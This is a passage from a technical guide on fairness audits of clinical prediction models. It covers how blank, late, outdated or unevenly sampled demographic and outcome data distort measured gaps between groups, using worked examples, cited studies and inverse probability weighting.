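The study assumed that demographic data were correct, but it suggests why blank fields may matter in a hospital audit. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have both a low risk score and no recorded race. Dropping patients with no recorded race could therefore remove many of those the model missed and make its true positive rate look too high. If one group contains more such patients than another, the audit could understate the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

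A demographic field can also have invisible gaps. If registration software enters "non-Hispanic" whenever nobody answers, the auditor will find no blanks to count, and the methods in this section will not help. The auditor has to treat these cases as wrong entries.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds show how far the blanks could move a result without any assumption about why they are blank. Suppose a group has $n$ recorded patients with the outcome, of whom the model flagged $k$. Another $b_F$ flagged patients and $b_M$ missed patients with the outcome have a blank field. The group's real true positive rate $t$ is lowest if all the missed patients with blanks belong to the group and none of the flagged ones do. It is highest in the opposite case:

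$$\frac{k}{n+b_M}\le t\le\frac{k+b_F}{n+b_F}.$$

For group 1, the lower bound is 600/880, or 68.2%, and the upper bound is 720/920, or 78.3%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 65% to 81%. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error, but the two bounds would stay as far apart if the share of blanks stayed the same.

Bounds on a gap have to treat both groups together, because each patient with a blank belongs to only one of them. The gap is largest if the 80 missed patients belong to group 1 and the 120 flagged ones to group 0:

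$$\frac{3{,}320}{4{,}120}-\frac{600}{880}=0.806-0.682=0.124.$$

The gap is smallest if the patients are the other way round, which gives 78.4% minus 78.3%, or 0.2 points. An auditor who compared the two groups' lower bounds would get a gap of 10.2 points, but would be counting the same 80 missed patients in both groups. Leaving group 0 at its recorded 80% would also be wrong, because it ignores the patients with blank fields who belong in that group.

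The same problem arises with more groups. If a third group also had 800 recorded patients, 600 of them flagged, its lower bound would be 68.2% too. But the two groups could not both have a rate that low, because each bound assumes that all 80 missed patients belong to that one group. If the missed patients were split equally between them, each group would have a rate of 71.4%.

The problem can also affect several metrics for one group, since assigning a patient to that group may change more than one of them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) provides methods for calculating exactly which combinations of values several disparity measures can take, given the data.

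Extra information narrows the bounds. If the auditor learned that 50 of the 200 patients with blanks belonged to group 1, without knowing which ones, that group's rate would be between 70.6% and 76.5%. The gap would be between 2.3 and 9.4 points.

Population data can sometimes provide information about a missing demographic field. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. Census data show how ethnicity varies by occupation. The paper's method lists combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit the available data, then calculates the gap in positive prediction rates for each.

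Ramineni and colleagues tested this in 25,000 simulated cases, each with three yes-or-no variables, and the range always included the true gap. The average of the possible gaps was much less reliable. Its errors averaged nearly zero across the cases, but their standard deviation was about 15 points. An auditor should therefore report the range and be wary of treating its average as the true gap.

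The most extreme assignments are often implausible, so an auditor can work out which assignments would change a decision. Suppose the hospital would act on a gap of 8 points, and that a sixth of the flagged patients with blanks belong to group 1, as among recorded patients with the outcome. For the gap to reach 8 points, at least 44 of the 80 missed patients with blanks (55%) would then have to belong to group 1. Group 1 makes up 20% of the missed patients on record, and the same share of the 80 would be about 16. The hospital can then judge whether a share as high as 55% is believable.

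### Anterior's audit of its prior authorization system

In a real audit, blanks may far outnumber entries. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* describes a system that reads clinical documents and recommends either approving a treatment or sending the case to a person for review. The company counted an error whenever the system disagreed with the nurse who reviewed the case, and decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points in error rates. It searched the clinical documents for each patient's race and found a usable entry in only about 920 of the 7,166 cases.

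The error rate was 6.7% for non-White patients and 7.3% for White patients. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points lower for non-White patients to 3.7 points higher, just inside the 5-point limit. But the test's power was only 0.51, so it would have detected a real 5-point gap about half the time. After the company adjusted for the insurer's guideline and one other characteristic, such as sex or age, every interval extended beyond 5 points. The company judged the evidence on race inconclusive, but found no meaningful gaps by sex, age or socioeconomic status.

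That conclusion was right, and the blanks weaken the evidence further. Dropping the cases with no documented race assumes that, within each racial group, the system makes errors equally often whether or not the documents mention race. That assumption could be false if longer documents mention race more often and are also harder for the system to read. The published figures imply an error rate of 7.2% in cases with a documented race and 5.9% in the rest. The difference could be due to chance, so this check neither supports the assumption nor clearly refutes it.

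With so many blanks, the bounds on error rates are too wide to be useful. There were roughly 370 errors among the cases without a usable race entry. The non-White error rate would be about 71% if all of those patients were non-White and everyone else without a documented race was White, and about 0.2% in the opposite case.

Anterior also had to handle blanks when it adjusted other comparisons for race. In its main analysis, it treated "Unknown" as a category. This kept all the cases, but the adjustment distinguished White from non-White patients in only 13% of them. When Anterior dropped the unknown cases instead, the interval for the socioeconomic gap widened from about 5 points to 21.

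The test would reach the usual target of 80% power with about twice as many cases with documented race, in the same proportions. But if those cases also came from documents that happened to mention race, the larger audit would depend on the same untested assumption. Finding out the race of even a few hundred randomly chosen patients from the other 6,200 cases would test that assumption directly.

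## Choosing the audit date when demographic data arrive late

Records keep changing after a patient's visit, so an audit's result can depend on the day the auditor extracts the data. Staff may enter a patient's race months late, keep an old address after the patient moves, or learn of a diagnosis long after the illness began. Each delay causes a different error in how the audit counts the patient.

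| Lag | How the audit counts the patient | Whether waiting helps |
|---|---|---|
| Group recorded late | In no group | Yes, once staff fill in the field |
| Value out of date | In a former group | No, unless someone asks the patient again |
| Outcome recorded late | In the right group, but as someone without the outcome | Yes, if the outcome ever reaches the data |

### How late entries change a rate

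Suppose staff record demographic group late for 40% of the group 1 patients who have the outcome. The model's true positive rate is 70% among the patients whose group is recorded early and 80% among the rest. An audit run before the late entries arrive gives a rate of 70% for group 1. The rate for all group 1 patients with the outcome is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80%, or 74%.

If half of the late entries have arrived, the audit reports 72.5%. In general, let $u$ be the share of the group's patients with the outcome whose field is still blank on the audit date. Then

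$$t_{\text{complete}}-t_{\text{audit}}=u\,(t_{\text{blank}}-t_{\text{recorded}}).$$

Delay distorts the gap between two groups only when it changes their measured rates by different amounts. If group 0's rate is 80% for early and late patients alike, the early audit shows a gap of 10 points and the complete audit shows a gap of 6. But if group 0 also has 40% late entries, with rates of 80% for early patients and 90% for late ones, its complete rate is 84% and the gap stays at 10 points.

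### Reporting delays in 5.3 million patient records

Gosciak and colleagues measured reporting delay for 5,310,700 adults at more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. The practices send data to a registry, which adds a dated entry for every change and keeps the old entries. A patient's delay began when the registry first received their birth date or when the practice first sent anyone's race, whichever was later. It ended when the patient's own race or ethnicity arrived.

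More than 73% of the patients had some delay, and over half had a delay of at least 60 days. Patients with a delay were older, sicker and more likely to be White.

| | No delay | Some delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| White | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| HbA1c test (a blood test for diabetes) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Average visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |

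Oddly, the patients who came in most often had the most delayed entries, and the study could not establish why. Reluctance to answer does not seem to be the main reason, since patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race were about as likely to be White as other patients. Ignoring each patient's first dated entry cut the share of patients with a delay by about 20 percentage points, so incomplete registration at the first visit probably explains some of the delay. Delays also varied with the record software a practice used.

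The researchers then reconstructed how an assessment of 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018 would have looked at successive dates. They kept the health outcomes fixed and varied only the race data, using what was available at each date. Immediately after the quarter ended, the registry had recorded the race of 59% of these patients. The rates of six health outcomes in each racial group were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, and nearly all were too low because the patients whose race was missing were less healthy. Three years later, the registry had recorded the race of 99.85% of the patients, and the average error was below 0.1 percentage points.

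| Outcome | Average error in a group's rate (points) | Average error in a gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| HbA1c test | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The gaps were more accurate than the rates because errors in the same direction partly cancel. But the gaps weren't consistently too large or too small. Early assessments understated the gap about 74% of the time for depression and overstated it about 52% of the time for diabetes. For electrocardiograms, they showed the gap in the wrong direction 14% of the time.

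The errors were often larger locally. In Arkansas, an early assessment would have found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With three more years of race data, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 points, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Within individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points.

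Estimating the missing race data with BIFSG, which uses names and addresses, helped only partly. BIFSG separated Hispanic patients from others well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but its AUROC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was only 0.68. It reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes, though only slightly for some. It clearly reduced the average error in the gaps between groups for only three outcomes: diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests. BIFSG often overestimated the rates for minority groups but never those for White patients, so it could correct a rate and still leave the gap wrong.

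This is the best evidence available on reporting delay, but the researchers chose early 2018 partly because the average delay was long then, and delays made little difference in the early-2019 cohort. The dates also record when data reached the registry, so a clinic that asked about race promptly but sent its data late counts as delayed. A hospital that audits its own records might have shorter delays.

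The study also excluded about 900,000 patients, roughly 11% of the total, whose race was never recorded or was unreadable. That was reasonable for a study of delay, but an auditor working at the time can't tell which missing values will eventually be recorded. If the same share were missing from the early-2018 cohort, the registry would have recorded race for only about 53% of all patients at the first assessment.

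Most importantly for a fairness audit, the study measured differences in health outcomes and did not test a model's errors. Late demographic entries would bias a true positive rate only if, among patients with the outcome, the model flagged those with late entries at a different rate from those with early ones. That is plausible, since patients with more visits give a model more data, but Gosciak and colleagues leave the question to future research.

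### Values that go out of date

Delaying an audit can allow missing demographic data to arrive, but values already recorded tend to become less accurate. A patient who registered as a man may now identify as a woman, and one who registered in a poor neighborhood may have moved to a rich one, so a complete field can still be out of date.

There is much less evidence on outdated gender and address fields than on late race data. In the registry data, fewer than 1% of patients had their race reported more than once. When the same adults are surveyed about their race several years apart, a larger share than that change their answer, so practices probably aren't asking patients again.

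An outdated entry is a kind of misclassification, so the attenuation formula applies if the error is unrelated to the model's prediction. Suppose an audit compares patients from poor and rich neighborhoods, and among patients with the outcome, 12% of those listed in each kind of neighborhood now live in the other. The real gap is then multiplied by 0.88 + 0.88 − 1, or 0.76, so a gap of 10 points appears as 7.6. But the formula fails if patients who rarely visit have both older addresses and lower risk scores, which is likely.

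The newest demographic value isn't always the right one for an audit. If the model scored a patient in January and the patient moved to another neighborhood in June, an audit of the January score by neighborhood should usually use the January address. An auditor who has only the current address would put the patient in the wrong neighborhood, even though the record is up to date.

Some data systems discard old values. *Medicare Enrollment Data Maturity* (2026), a guide from Medicare's research database, the Chronic Conditions Warehouse, describes the file that contains Medicare patients' demographic data. A full refresh each month overwrites any monthly values that have changed, and the file becomes final a year after the calendar year ends. By the end of 2023, that year's file included 99.3% of the people in the final version. The guide checked changes in enrollment and insurance coverage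 but not in race, sex or address.

The Chronic Conditions Warehouse (2026) overwrites Medicare's patient assessment files with a new version every month for a year. Facilities can submit corrections for two years, so corrections from the second year never reach the research files.

### Outcomes that arrive late

An outcome recorded late affects more metrics than a demographic group recorded late, because the patient is first counted among people without the outcome and later among those with it. Suppose group 1 has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 fall ill. By the first audit date, 600 of them have a diagnosis in the data, and the model had flagged 480 of those 600. The other 400 are diagnosed later, and the model had flagged 220 of them. It also flagged 450 of the 9,000 people who stayed well.

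| Metric for group 1 | First audit | Complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| True positive rate | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| False positive rate | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 41.7% | 60.9% |

The first audit makes the model look better at finding ill patients, and worse at avoiding false alarms, than it is. If group 0's diagnoses arrive promptly and its true positive rate is 80%, the first audit shows no gap in that rate, although the real gap is 10 points.

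Insurance claims are a common source of outcome data, and their delays are fairly predictable. US providers have up to a year to bill Medicare for a service. According to the Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026), Medicare's processors had handled 44% of inpatient claims for July 2023 by the end of that month and 93% by the end of August. But providers and processors can revise claims, and it took four months after the month of service for 95% of inpatient claims to become final, and five months for home health claims.

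Other claims data have different delays. According to DQ Atlas, a federal guide to Medicaid data quality, preliminary Medicaid research files generally allow six months for late claims, and final files allow 12. *Use of Open Claims vs Closed Claims in Health Outcomes Research* gives typical lags of one to three weeks for data from pharmacies and billing intermediaries, and five to six months for data from insurers. An auditor who combines these sources could see more recent outcomes for patients with one kind of insurance than for those with another.

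Disease registries can be much slower. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* cites an analysis of European cancer registries in which the median time from diagnosis of colorectal cancer to registration was 600 to 700 days. Researchers using US registries adjust for this with delay factors, which scale up early case counts based on how much past counts grew. *Trends in Prostate Cancer Incidence and Mortality Rates* and *The COVID‐19 pandemic and associated declines in cancer incidence by race/ethnicity* both used factors that varied by race, ethnicity and registry. The factors also varied by stage in the first paper and by age in the second.

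A delay factor for each group can correct a count of cases but not a true positive rate. In the example, scaling the 600 early diagnoses up to 1,000 would turn 480 flagged and 120 missed patients into 800 and 200, leaving the rate at 80%. To correct the rate, the auditor would need separate factors for flagged and missed patients.

### Illness that never reaches the record

Delays in claims data begin only after a clinician has made a diagnosis, which may itself take years. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. The researchers could therefore identify people whose results were in the range for a disease that their records did not mention.

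| Blood result at enrollment | No record of the condition | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease range | 32% | 55% |
| Anemia range | 62% | 31% |

Some of these people did not need a diagnosis, because a single blood test can't establish one and a doctor may reasonably ignore a borderline result. But even after a first abnormal result in primary care, only 38% of people with anemia-range values had a diagnosis or treatment recorded within a year.

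The delay in recording anemia also differed between groups. Among people with no earlier record of anemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have it recorded within five years, and people in the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than those in the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. An audit based on recorded anemia would miss a larger share of cases among white and better-off patients, the opposite of what many auditors would expect.

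Late outcomes can change which model looks best. For anemia, Jeong and colleagues compared a model trained on blood results with one trained on diagnoses from the following five years. The first model's AUROC was 0.08 higher for detecting low hemoglobin at enrollment but 0.06 lower for predicting a later diagnosis. A hospital that wanted to find undiagnosed anemia could therefore have chosen the worse model if it had waited five years and compared the two on later diagnoses. For diabetes, where most cases eventually reached the record, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood test.

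A model's errors by group can also depend on how much of a patient's history is available. Sun, Bear Don't Walk and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Time to Diagnosis*, trained models to recognize 29 conditions in the records of about 195,000 patients at one US medical center, then tested them on records that stopped at various points in the three years before diagnosis. The model for Crohn's disease detected a larger share of male than female cases at every point, but the gap narrowed as records accumulated. An auditor should therefore compare patients at a similar stage, as well as on the same calendar date.

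### Drawing the delay curve

To decide how long to wait, an auditor needs a delay curve, which gives the share of entries that have arrived after each number of days. *Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes*, a Danish study of hospital admissions, is a simple example. It compared data extracted after 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 days with the complete data after four months. The one-day data contained 41% to 62% of each week's admissions and missed a rise in cases. After eight days the range was 87% to 93%, and after 29 days it was 96% to 99%.

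For demographic fields, the auditor should draw the curve from patients whose first visit was long enough ago for most late entries to have arrived. If a patient first came three months ago, any recorded group was entered within three months, so including recent patients would make the delays look too short.

A delay curve also has to follow the same patients over time. *The COVID Racial Data Tracker Experience* (2022) reports that a federal dataset had race and ethnicity for 43% of US COVID-19 cases in May 2020 and 65% in April 2021. The increase could come from late entries for old cases, better recording of new ones, or both, so the two figures don't form a delay curve.

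Auditors should draw separate curves by demographic group, by site, and by whether the model flagged the patient, since care managers may fill in flagged patients' entries sooner. The curves by group can include only patients whose group was eventually recorded, so auditors should also report how many patients never had a group recorded.

The formula for late entries then gives a waiting period. Suppose the hospital wants each group's rate to be within 1 point of its final value, and past data suggest that the rates for patients with and without an entry differ by at most 10 points. The auditor should wait until no more than 10% of each group's patients with the outcome still have a blank demographic field. The gap between two groups' rates could still be off by up to 2 points, because the errors may be in opposite directions.

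Part of this wait may not delay the audit. UC Davis had to wait 12 months for its outcomes anyway, and a similar audit that relied on Medicare claims would need about four more months for most claims to become final. Race entries that arrive 60 days late would not affect an audit at 16 months, but they would affect a comparison of positive prediction rates on the day the model runs, the one audit that needs no outcomes.

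### Rebuilding and rerunning an audit

To rebuild past audits, a hospital has to keep its old data. For each demographic value, it should record the date the value became true, if known, the date staff entered it, and the date it reached the audit data. It should add new values in new rows instead of replacing old ones. If a supplier overwrites its files, as happens with Medicare's research database, the auditor should save a copy of each version. The hospital should also save every prediction and record which version of the model made it, since running today's model on old patients would test a different model.

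The auditor can then pick a past date, remove every entry that arrived later and calculate the metrics as they would have looked on that date. Repeating this with the outcomes held fixed, as in the primary care study, isolates the effect of late demographic data, while holding the groups fixed and removing only the late outcomes isolates the effect of those outcomes. If past audits settled to within a point of their final results after nine months, nine months is a sensible first guess at how long to wait before the next one.

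Current audits should also run more than once, on dates fixed before anyone sees the results. For a model that predicts admissions over 12 months, the auditor might compare positive prediction rates on day one, treat the audit at 16 months as the main result, and rerun it at 28 months. Each rerun should use the same patients and predictions, so that the auditor can attribute a changed result to late or corrected data.

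More audits also mean more false alarms. If a hospital tests four separate sets of patients at the usual 5% level and no real gap exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. Reruns on the same patients add less risk because their results are correlated, but an auditor who searches them for a significant result will still get a false alarm more than 5% of the time when no real gap exists.

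Small samples can inflate the measured gap, so a rerun could also show a smaller gap just because more patients now have a recorded group. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) considers a model with a rate of 50% in both groups. If an auditor reports only the size of the gap, samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other give an average gap of 2.0 points, although the real gap is zero. With half as many people in each group, the average is 2.8 points. Reporting which group is ahead, and keeping the sign when averaging, avoids this bias.

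The statistical method also needs to be chosen in advance, because an auditor who picks one for its clearer answers may get more wrong answers too. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu tested whether updating a model had changed its gap in true positive rates. Switching from one standard way of calculating confidence intervals to another, with the same data and interval width, raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43.

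### Waiting or acting early

If the gap is real, delaying the audit means the model misses more patients before anyone detects the problem. Suppose 50 members of group 1 have the outcome each month and the model's true positive rate is 10 percentage points lower for them than for group 0. The model then misses five more of them each month than it would at group 0's rate, which is 80 more by the time of an audit at 16 months.

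*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before outcomes arrive a blind period, and notes that it can last days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm for falling accuracy in a simulated mental health model. The alarm came several steps late when outcomes were delayed by a week, and never came when they were delayed by a month. The test's design partly explains the missing alarm, because the month's delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but a hospital that replaces its model every year would have much the same problem with a 12-month outcome.

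Frequent checks are easier when outcomes arrive quickly. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) compares how well a deployed model predicted circulatory failure in men and women over 18-day periods. The difference in AUROC briefly peaked at 0.31, and a running statistic for detecting changes in that difference just crossed its warning threshold. An annual average could have hidden such a spike. Short periods contain few cases, though, so a brief spike may also be chance.

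A hospital can run an early audit and then a main audit once more demographic data have arrived. It can publish the early result as provisional, with bounds that account for the missing data, and match its response to the strength of the evidence. A large early gap could justify having nurses review unflagged patients in the affected group, which does little harm if the gap later disappears. Replacing the model could wait for the main audit, unless even the most favorable bound shows serious harm.

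The provider should not choose the audit date, because it could gain from delay. In the example of late diagnoses, a hospital could publish the first audit, which showed equal true positive rates, and never mention the 10-point gap that appeared later. It could also improve an early result by filling in race first for patients the model had flagged. Gosciak and colleagues warn that providers might benefit from delays in reporting in this way, intentionally or not. Michigan's Medicaid program already ties some payments to reductions in health disparities, so money can be at stake. A regulator or buyer could set the audit dates in the contract and require the provider to report the share of blank fields at each date, separately for flagged and missed patients.

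## Patients and outcomes missing from the audit sample

Waiting does not help if a patient never enters the data or never gets tested for the illness the model predicts. When different kinds of patients go missing from different groups, an audit can show a gap between groups that the model treats alike, even if every demographic field is correct.

Suppose groups 1 and 0 each contain 2,000 people with a disease, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. In both groups the model would find 50% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, so its true positive rate is 70% for each. All the cases in group 0 reach the hospital. In group 1, all the severe cases but only a quarter of the mild ones reach the hospital.

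| Group 1's cases | In the population | In the hospital's data | Flagged, of those in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,025 |

Only a fifth of group 1's recorded cases are mild, so the audit gives group 1 a rate of 1,025/1,250, or 82%, against 70% for group 0. The model appears to favor the group with worse access to care. The same pattern can also hide a real problem. If the model found only 40% of mild and 80% of severe cases in group 1, its real rate for the group would be 60%, but the audit would show 72%, slightly better than group 0.

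The odds formula for misrecorded groups also applies here, with $s_F$ and $s_M$ as the shares of flagged and missed cases that reach the data. In the first example, those shares are 73% and 37.5%, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 4.56 and the rate from 70% to 82%. As with misrecorded groups, the rate would stay at 70% if equal shares of flagged and missed cases reached the data.

The right figure for group 1 also depends on whom the model affects. It is 82% if a hospital uses the model only for patients who come in, but not if an insurer uses it for all its members.

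### No care, or care elsewhere

People who get no care are absent from a hospital's data. Insurance claims cover many hospitals but omit uninsured patients and care that patients pay for themselves. Research datasets lose more people because patients must agree to take part. *Household income and health‐related quality of life in children receiving treatment* describes a leukemia study that enrolled 63% of 218 eligible patients. Black patients made up 9.9% of those who enrolled and 22.2% of those who did not. When the researchers allowed for moderate or extreme selection bias, children on public insurance had a worse quality of life than other children, contrary to the main result. A model audit on the enrolled children would miss the same patients, although this study measured health rather than model errors.

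Many patients also get care from several organizations that do not share records. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, compared the records of a Florida health network with the same patients' Medicaid claims. By their measure, the network's records held on average 20% of the care that appeared in the claims. The true average is probably lower, because they excluded patients whose figure was zero.

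Records that omit some of a patient's care also omit diagnoses. The network's records understated a standard score of serious illness by an average of 2.24 points for patients with less than 10% of their care recorded there, and by 0.34 points for those with at least 80%. An auditor who relied on these records would count many ill patients as healthy.

The effect on a fairness metric depends on which patients are admitted elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 members of a group have an unplanned admission, 800 of them at the hospital that runs the model and 200 at other hospitals. The model flagged 600 of the 800 but only 80 of the 200, because it had little data on them. The group's actual true positive rate is 68%, but the hospital calculates 75% because it sees only its own admissions.

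Care elsewhere may also make little difference. *Screening for the high-need population* used a statewide feed of hospital visits to find patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee who had at least three emergency visits or hospital stays in six months. Vanderbilt's own data identified 99.1% of them, with no meaningful difference by race or insurance. But the study included only people who had visited Vanderbilt at least once, and it counted frequent visits, which would be harder to miss than a single diagnosis made elsewhere.

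### Failed record linkage

Auditors often get outcomes such as deaths and readmissions by linking two sets of records. If the link fails, a patient who died can look like a survivor. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested the method used to link hospital records in England, using records of children in intensive care. The method missed 4.1% of true matches, which made the readmission rate 3.8% too low, and errors were more common for ethnic minority patients. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* found that among mental health patients in South East London, white patients were more likely to be matched than patients from any other recorded ethnic group.

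Such differences are common but not universal. The review *Data Linkage* found 14 studies that compared linkage rates by race or ethnicity. Seven found lower rates in minority groups and five found no difference. One Australian study found lower rates for mothers born in Australia, who more often gave birth in private hospitals that did not supply full names.

Links can also fail more often for sicker patients. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* compared 297 missed links between mothers' and babies' hospital records with 71,884 correct ones. The babies with missed links were more often non-White, and 30.3% of them had a medical condition, compared with 8.7% of correctly linked babies. If a model detects severe cases more easily than mild ones, losing severe cases from the audit sample makes its true positive rate look too low, which is the opposite of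 the error in the worked example.

Record quality may affect linkage accuracy as much as a patient's demographic group does. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, had reviewers check 62,000 pairs of records from four Indiana sources, then tested a common linkage method against the reviewers' decisions. For White, Black and Asian patients, the method did worse on newborn screening records than on records from a statewide health exchange. It also did worse where more demographic data were missing. The paper gives the lowest share of true matches found for any racial group as 85% in its abstract but 58% in its results, so it is unclear how badly the method did for that group.

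Linkage also limits studies of demographic errors. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, for example, covers only patients whose records were linked to census data.

### Exclusion for too few visits

Analysts often drop patients with little data, for example by requiring a year of history or at least one prescription. Such rules improve the average record but change who is in the sample. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 such rules to four datasets totaling about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, requiring a medication record kept 33% of patients and requiring six years of history kept 18%. Sixteen of the 19 rules removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. The pattern was similar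 for most groups in All of Us, a US research program that recruits volunteers.

At Cedars-Sinai, dropping sparse records removed a larger share of patients of unknown race than of any other group. This step can make the race field look more complete even though no missing values have been filled in. An auditor who counts blanks only afterward will underestimate them.

These rules are also more likely to include sick people, who have more tests and prescriptions. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and a health grade from an anesthesiologist. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A rule that requires laboratory results could therefore remove mild cases, much as poor access to care does. If it removes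 more of them from one group than from another, the measured gap between the groups changes.

An auditor can compare the patients a data rule keeps with those it drops to check, in part, whether the rule skews the sample. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, 181,036 of 454,612 young adults at a New York health system met the study's rule for having enough data. Medicaid covered 23.2% of those kept and 21.6% of those dropped, so excluding most patients need not change the mix much, at least by insurance.

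Results from one place may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues suggest using only patients with at least 30% of their care in the network's records. Their published counts imply that this rule would keep about 25% of White patients, 28% of Black patients and 17% of Hispanic patients in a Florida network. In a Louisiana network, Hispanic patients were the most likely to qualify.

Most hospitals can't apply that rule directly because they have no linked claims, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict who would meet it. Among patients who met the rule, the model rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of White patients. After the researchers adjusted the model for fairness, those rates were 46% and 50%. The gap shrank partly because the model rejected more White patients who qualified.

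Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend reporting the size of each group before and after applying any rule that excludes sparse records. An auditor should also run the audit with and without those records. If the gap changes, the rule is affecting the result, although the outcomes in the sparse records may be less reliable.

### Outcomes known only for some patients

A patient can have a full record and still have no known outcome, because a hospital often confirms a disease only if a clinician orders a test. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the general case, where a decision-maker sees outcomes only for people it has accepted. To calculate fairness metrics that require outcomes, the decision-maker can use only the accepted people or predict the missing outcomes with a second model, whose errors can distort the measured gap between groups. Anterior's audit had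 a similar limit because its error rates covered only cases that a nurse had reviewed.

Analysts often count untested hospital patients as healthy, but they can also drop them from the audit. The true positive rate is the same either way, because it is calculated only from confirmed cases. The false positive rate differs, because counting untested patients as healthy means that an untested patient who is ill and flagged by the model is recorded as a false positive.

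The model can affect who gets tested. Suppose 1,000 members of a group are ill and the model flags 700 of them. Doctors see the flags and test 90% of the flagged patients but only 30% of the 300 the model missed. The audit then includes 630 flagged cases and 90 missed ones, so the true positive rate appears to be 88% instead of 70%.

Testing can also differ by race. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Michigan on age, sex, main complaint and urgency.

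| Test | White patients minus Black patients, Boston | White patients minus Black patients, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (a test for heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The differences are small, and for troponin they go the other way, but even a small difference can affect an audit. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures at 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits, a relative difference of about 8%. Suppose that 8% of infections went undetected among 1,000 Black patients with serious infections, of whom the model had flagged 700. If the 80 undetected infections were spread proportionally between flagged and unflagged patients, the measured true positive rate would stay at 70%. If all 80 were among the unflagged patients, it would rise to 700/920, or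 76%.

Some tests are done at similar rates in men and women. Among intensive care patients with sepsis, Pradhan and colleagues found no significant sex difference in first-day lactate testing, and women had only about 6% fewer lactate measurements over the whole stay. An auditor therefore needs to check how evenly the test that defines the outcome is used across groups.

### Inverse probability weighting

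Inverse probability weighting extends the reweighting already described for blank fields to people missing from the sample altogether. Here, $S=1$ means that a person is in the sample, and $U$ stands for whatever determines selection. The worked example has four steps.

1. Define the target population. Here it is everyone in group 1 who has the disease.
2. Estimate each kind of person's chance of being in the sample, $P(S=1 \mid U)$. It is 25% for mild cases and 100% for severe ones.
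3. Give each person in the sample a weight of one divided by that chance. Each mild case counts as four people and each severe case as one.
4. Calculate the metric with the weights:

$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_i w_i\hat Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{4\times125+1\times900}{4\times250+1\times1{,}000}=\frac{1{,}400}{2{,}000}=70\%.$$

The second step is the hard one, because the hospital has no data on people who never came. The auditor needs an outside source, such as a survey that tests a random sample of residents. If half of group 1's cases are mild in the survey, compared with a fifth in the hospital's data, the auditor can weight mild cases by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and severe cases by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A mild case still counts four times as much as a severe one, so the result is again 70%.

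Weighting works under two conditions. First, the auditor must have observed the causes of selection, so that among people with the same $U$, those in the sample resemble those outside it. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the auditor would know only that 1,250 of group 1's 2,000 cases were in the data. Every sampled case in the group would get the same weight of 1.6, and the rate would stay at 82%.

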